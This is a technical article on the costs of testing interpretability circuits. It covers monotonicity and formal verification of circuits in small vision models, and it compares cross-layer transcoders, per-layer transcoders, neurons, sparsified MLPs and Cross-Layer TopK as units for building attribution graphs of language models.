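Besides missing backup mechanisms, removing features one at a time can make useless features look essential. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) illustrate this in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* with a small logic circuit, part of which works as follows.

Three units feed an output that is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The first unit copies input B, and the other two copy input A. The two copies of A always cancel, so the output equals B. The circuit still gives the right answer when both copies of A are removed, but removing only one breaks it, which makes each copy look necessary.

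A language model could contain a similar pair, with one feature promoting a wrong answer and another suppressing it. Removing only the second would make the model answer wrongly, but removing both would leave its answer unchanged. A researcher who tested them separately might conclude that the second feature is part of how the model finds the right answer.

One test per component is enough if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, a property that Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. In that case, if removing any single component breaks the circuit, removing any larger group must break it too. If the circuit still worked without the group, it would also work after all but one of the group were added back. It would then be missing only one component, and the tests have already shown that it breaks when any one is removed.

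Attribution graphs don't generally have this property, because they contain features that suppress others. Without it, researchers get weaker guarantees for the same number of tests:

| Guarantee | Growth in the number of tests | For 2,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| At least one feature is necessary | Logarithmic | about 11 |
| No single feature can go | Quadratic | up to about 4 million |
| No group of features can go, if the circuit is monotonic | Linear | 2,000 |

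The figures in the last column are rough estimates for a single attribution graph. The second guarantee needs so many tests because removing one feature can make another unnecessary, so the program has to keep rechecking the remaining features until it can't remove any more.

Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, monotonicity holds if the circuit has to give the right output across a range of inputs and of values for the missing components. Each test then takes much more computation than a single forward pass, but fewer tests are needed.

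### What does a proof cost?

To run such tests, Hadad and colleagues used a verifier, a program that tries to prove a statement about every input in a continuous region. They joined each network to a copy of the proposed circuit, gave both the same input, and used the verifier to try to prove that their outputs never differed by more than a set amount. Starting from the whole network, they removed one component at a time and left it out if the proof still succeeded.

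They compared this with the usual approach of checking the outputs on sampled inputs. The networks were small image classifiers and similar vision models, and the components were single neurons for MNIST and image filters for the other three:

| Dataset | Time with samples | Time with proofs | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Average circuit size, samples / proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
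| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.31 s | 612 s | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 s | 991 s | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft runway images) | 0.01 s | 180 s | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 |

Proofs took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long as sampling. The circuits found with proofs all held across the whole region and were only slightly larger than those from sampling. Most of the circuits from sampling failed for some input close to the ones researchers had checked.

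A second experiment varied the values of the missing components instead of the circuit's inputs. Proofs took about 3 to 90 minutes per circuit. When researchers set the missing components to zero or to their average values, only 33% to 63% of the resulting circuits worked across the full range of values.

Hadad and colleagues also removed sets of up to three components to find out how small a circuit could be. If removing a pair breaks a monotonic network, every working circuit must contain at least one of the two. Combining many such facts gives a minimum size. In some runs, the circuit they had found by removing one component at a time was exactly this size, so that search had found a circuit of the smallest possible size with much less computation.

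These methods aren't ready for attribution graphs of language models. Current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models, and a continuous region of inputs makes less sense for text than for images, since there is nothing halfway between two words. The second experiment is closer to what researchers need, because a proof that covers a range of activation values would show that a result holds for every steering factor in that range, so they wouldn't have to choose one. For now, researchers can try several factors and report all the results, but the failures in the vision models show that a result can hold at every value tried and still fail in between.

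## Does building the graph from other units make testing cheaper?

Building the graph from other units can reduce the work each test takes, but extra reading or extra steps to test usually offset some of that reduction. The main alternatives are per-layer transcoders, the model's own neurons, and cross-layer transcoders with a different limit on active features.

### Per-layer transcoders

In a 26-layer model, the average CLT feature has about seven times as many parameters as a per-layer transcoder feature. But Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs did at least as well with the same training compute, because they needed far fewer features to reach the same performance.

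One reason is that models often write the same information at several layers. In many models, the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer and normalization divides by its size, so anything an early layer writes fades relative to the rest unless later layers write it again. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature at each layer that repeats the information, whereas one cross-layer feature can cover all of those layers. This helps explain why the paths for the Copenhagen prompt are longer with per-layer transcoders.

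Long chains also break more easily, because one missing "Copenhagen" feature ends the path in an error node. The per-layer "telephone" graph has a lower replacement score, so less of it consists of complete paths that a researcher could test.

A per-layer feature is simpler to perturb, though, because it writes to only one layer. There is no layer range to choose and no risk of counting the feature's effect twice. In the earlier worked example, this would cut the number of runs from 100,000 to 10,000.

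A longer chain also gives a test more chances to fail. In the CLT's graph of the Copenhagen prompt, features in layer 1 write directly to all the later layers, so constrained patching can almost guarantee the predicted change in a "Denmark" feature's input. In the per-layer graph, suppressing the first of seven "Copenhagen" features guarantees little about the features after the second, because the later links depend on how the model's own MLPs respond.

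The per-layer graph also contains a "Denmark" feature that the "Copenhagen" features activate, and the two groups then reinforce each other. None of this appears in the CLT's graph. If the underlying model works this way, the CLT's graph takes less work to test partly because it leaves out steps, which is the bias discussed earlier.

Neither per-layer nor cross-layer transcoders clearly predict the effects of perturbations better. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the responses of the local replacement model and the underlying model, the cosine similarities were broadly similar for both kinds of transcoder. Per-layer transcoders had a smaller squared error one layer after the change, but in the largest per-layer transcoders the errors then grew slightly faster than in the cross-layer ones. The shorter paths in cross-layer transcoders may explain the difference.

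### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers can also use the model's MLP neurons as the graph's nodes, which avoids reconstruction error and the need to train a transcoder or load one into memory. To perturb a neuron, a researcher changes one number during an ordinary run and reads every other neuron's response from that run. With a transcoder, checking the inactive features can take more computation than the run itself.

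The usual objection to building graphs from neurons is that the circuits would be too large. Ameisen and colleagues kept only neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold, and these did worse than both kinds of transcoder. But activation is a poor guide to which units matter. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead chose neurons by their estimated effect on the output.

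They used Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons for each token, and four tasks in which a verb has to agree with its subject. The simplest is to continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". A harder one is to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have", and the other two involve relative clauses, as in "The athlete that the managers like". For each task, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to choose neurons and 40 other pairs to test them.

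They estimated the effects with RelP, which scores all the neurons in one backward pass. Like an attribution graph, RelP freezes attention patterns and normalization, but it also has to approximate the nonlinear part of each neuron. In Llama, a neuron essentially multiplies two numbers computed from the same input. RelP calculates the effect of changing each number while the other stays fixed, then halves both effects and adds them.

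Suppose both numbers are 2, so the neuron's activation is 4. Halving the input makes both numbers 1 and the activation 1, but RelP predicts 2. If the input is removed entirely, RelP correctly predicts 0. Although a neuron graph has no reconstruction error, its edges only approximate how the neurons respond, so it needs perturbation tests like any other graph.

### Testing a whole circuit at once

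Arora and colleagues tested their circuits by mean ablation, which sets a neuron to its average activation over a dataset. They measured the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one in four versions of the model: the full model, one with every MLP neuron at its average, one with only the circuit's neurons left active, and one with only the circuit's neurons at their averages. From these they calculated two quantities:

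faithfulness = (circuit active − all averaged) / (full model − all averaged)

completeness = (circuit averaged − all averaged) / (full model − all averaged)

For example, suppose the logit difference is 5 in the full model and 1 with every neuron set to its average. If the logit difference is 4.6 with the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.9. If it is 1.4 when only the circuit's neurons are set to their averages, the circuit's completeness is (1.4 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it should be able to do its job. This "completeness" is unrelated to an attribution graph's completeness score, for which higher is better.

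Averaged over the four tasks, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures. Circuits made from SAE features of the MLP outputs were about the same size. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons because those comparisons used the numbers in the MLP's output vector instead of the neurons' activations, which made the circuits about 100 times larger.

This test takes little computation, with four runs for each of 40 sentences, or 160 in total. It checks whether the neurons outside the circuit matter, which a few supernode experiments can't do. But the result is narrow. It concerns only the choice between singular and plural, so the circuit doesn't have to explain why the model is about to write a verb. Attention also works as usual during the test, so the circuit doesn't have to account for it either.

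The connections between neurons were much less sparse. The 1,000 highest-scoring neurons can have up to 500,000 edges between them, and Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 of these to reach a faithfulness above 80%. (The paper gives this as 10% of the candidate edges, but by its own count it is at least 20%.) A typical pruned transcoder graph has fewer edges, in the tens of thousands.

### What does a neuron mean?

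Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. For this prompt, 257 neurons passed their threshold for influence on the output. They manually picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". These groups match the ones in the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The descriptions came from an earlier project, in which a language model wrote 20 candidates for each neuron and another model selected the one that best predicted the neuron's activity.

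Some of the labels are only approximate. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un". The explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons. Researchers can perturb these one by one, unlike the separate signals inside an error node, but someone still has to work out what they do.

Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Arora and colleagues chose a steering factor between −4 and 4 for each group, which raises the same concerns as the choice of factor in transcoder experiments. A test of one "say a capital" neuron is more convincing because steering it by a factor between 0 and 2 could change the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. That result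 is much harder to explain by an unusually large steering factor or a lucky choice of prompt.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured more systematically how easy neurons are to interpret. A language model was shown ten passages that activate one neuron and ten that activate another, then asked which of the two neurons a new passage activated. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the passages were those that activated each neuron most strongly, but noticeably worse when the passages covered the whole range of activation.

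Neurons also did badly on narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 common phrases, such as "social security", the researchers found the transcoder feature and the neuron in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected it. They then checked whether the passage that activated each unit most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the phrases with transcoder features, and for none with neurons.

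When Gemma translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and all three also respond to unrelated things. Suppressing one of them may therefore remove more than the idea of red, which makes the result harder to interpret. The transcoder, by contrast, has features that respond specifically to red, each combining two to four neurons.

### Reconstructing activations or replacing the model?

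Nobody can read a graph with hundreds of thousands of neurons per token, so any usable graph leaves most of them out. The researchers behind *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* keep about 50 neurons per layer for each token, those with the largest positive or negative activations. They judge the resulting sparsified MLP in two ways:

- Reconstruction is how closely its output matches that of the real MLP. They measure it by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 1 for a method that always predicts the average output.
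- Replacement is how closely the whole model's predictions match the original when sparsified MLPs take the place of the real ones. They measure it by KL divergence.

An estimate with a large error can affect the model's behaviour less than one with a small error, because later layers don't use every part of an MLP's output equally. Suppose the output is (10, 1) and later layers use only the second number. An estimate of (0, 1) misses 99% of the output's squared length but doesn't change the model's behaviour, while an estimate of (10, 0) misses only 1% but loses the number that later layers use.

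In Gemma 3 4B, dropping the weaker neurons gave poor results on both measures, with an FVU above 1. The researchers then trained a linear map to correct each sparsified output. The map has about 6.6 million parameters per layer, compared with 1.3 billion for a per-layer transcoder with 262,000 features. After training, the sparsified MLPs had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a much higher FVU, and the pattern held in other models.

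The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour. This is reasonable, but they trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence, which may explain some of the neurons' advantage.

The replacement score of an attribution graph is counted as a measure of reconstruction, despite its name. On 30 prompts, graphs made with Gemma Scope, Google's public set of transcoders, scored higher than neuron graphs with the same number of active units, within the practical range of 10 to 100. Graphs made with transcoders trained by a different method did not score higher than the neuron graphs. A graph that kept every neuron would score 1, but it would be too large to read, so a readable neuron graph still leaves part of the computation unexplained.

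### Many transcoder features are copies of neurons

Neurons and transcoders partly overlap as units for building the graph, because many transcoder features have encoder and decoder vectors that closely match a single neuron's. In the last third of a model's layers, these "neuron features" make up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders tested.

Neuron features also respond to input changes more like the model than the other features do. The researchers compared how a small change in the input alters the outputs of the real MLP and of the transcoder. In the earlier example of an MLP that squares its input, they would compare the slopes at an input of 2, which are 4 for the MLP and 1.5 for the transcoder. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity was only about 0.3. It was the same for neuron features alone and about 0.05 for all the other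 features together.

These figures are for tiny changes, and removing a feature is a much larger one. But in a separate case study of Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of features that matched known arithmetic neurons cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Features that don't match a neuron also vary more between training runs and are the most likely to be artefacts of the transcoder, so a researcher who can run only a few perturbations should probably test those features.

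The study looked only briefly at cross-layer transcoders. In two of them, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. This fits the concern that cross-layer connections don't always follow the model's own steps, but the researchers treat the result as preliminary.

### Sharing one feature budget across layers

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cross-layer transcoder but changes how it limits the number of active features. Standard training uses a penalty, so researchers can't predict exactly how many features will be active and may need several runs to reach a target number. Cross-Layer TopK instead keeps the 360 highest-scoring features for each token from all 36 of the model's layers combined. A feature's score is its activation multiplied by the length of its concatenated decoder vectors.

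The comparison covered four cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for Qwen3-8B-Base, each with 32,768 features per layer, and used graphs built for the same 100 prompts. Per-Layer TopK is also a CLT, despite its name, but it keeps exactly ten features active in each layer. Cross-Layer BatchTopK limits the total number of active features across a batch of tokens during training and uses fixed thresholds afterwards.

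| CLT | Active features per token | FVU | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with a penalty | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The replacement score improves only modestly, and the completeness scores hardly differ. The JumpReLU version has the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute that score to its larger number of active features, which give the graph more paths.

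Fewer active features also mean fewer tests. A 20-token prompt has 7,200 feature nodes with Cross-Layer TopK and 9,040 with JumpReLU. Cross-Layer TopK therefore has 20% fewer single removals to test, 37% fewer pairs and about half as many triples.

In these experiments, doubling the number of active features lowered the error (FVU) by about 9%, but it would also double the number of single removals to test and quadruple the number of pairs. Doubling the size of the dictionary lowered the FVU by about 11% without adding active features, so most of the extra computation is in training.

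A fixed budget of active features also makes training faster, because GPUs can exchange only those features. On 128 GPUs, each step took 0.355 seconds instead of 1.025. At 8,192 tokens per step, this would cut the time for 3.2 billion tokens from about 14,200 GPU-hours to 4,900. The actual saving would be smaller, because training starts with ten times as many active features and gradually reduces them over the first quarter.

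Zhuo and colleagues evaluated reconstruction and graph scores but not perturbations, so it isn't clear that the graphs predict the model's behaviour any better. One reason for doubt is that their method gives layer 3 an average of 13.8 active features, although that layer is easy to reconstruct, and gives the last layer only 0.9. They point out that early features can write to all later layers with little extra penalty, which also makes it easy for a CLT to skip steps.

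### Where do the costs go?

The figures below come from different models and prompts, so only the first two rows are directly comparable. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Units | Training | Graph size | Average path | Unexplained influence | Agreement with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | Most parameters per feature | 88 active features per token | 2.3 steps | 39% | Good nearby, worse over many layers |
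| Per-layer transcoders | Fewer parameters per feature | More features for repeated information | 3.7 steps | 63% | Similar |
| Selected neurons | None | About 200 neurons for verb agreement | – | No reconstruction error, but many neurons left out | Nearly perfect for the whole circuit on verb agreement |
| Sparsified MLPs | A linear map per layer | About 50 neurons per layer and token | – | More than with Gemma Scope | Match or beat transcoders for tiny changes in late layers |
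| Cross-Layer TopK | 2.9 times faster per step | 360 active features per token | – | 38% | – |

Per-layer transcoders use less memory and remove the need to choose a layer range, but they leave the researcher with more links to test. Neurons require no extra training and are simpler to perturb, but they take more work to label and group, and the labels are less reliable. Cross-Layer TopK needs fewer resources to train and leaves fewer possible tests, without making the features harder to read, as far as anyone knows, but the researcher still has to test for skipped steps.

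The best choice of unit therefore depends on how many graphs someone needs. For a single output of a new model, neurons are the obvious place to start. If someone needs hundreds of graphs of the same model, a transcoder with clearer features is more likely to be worth the compute needed to train it.
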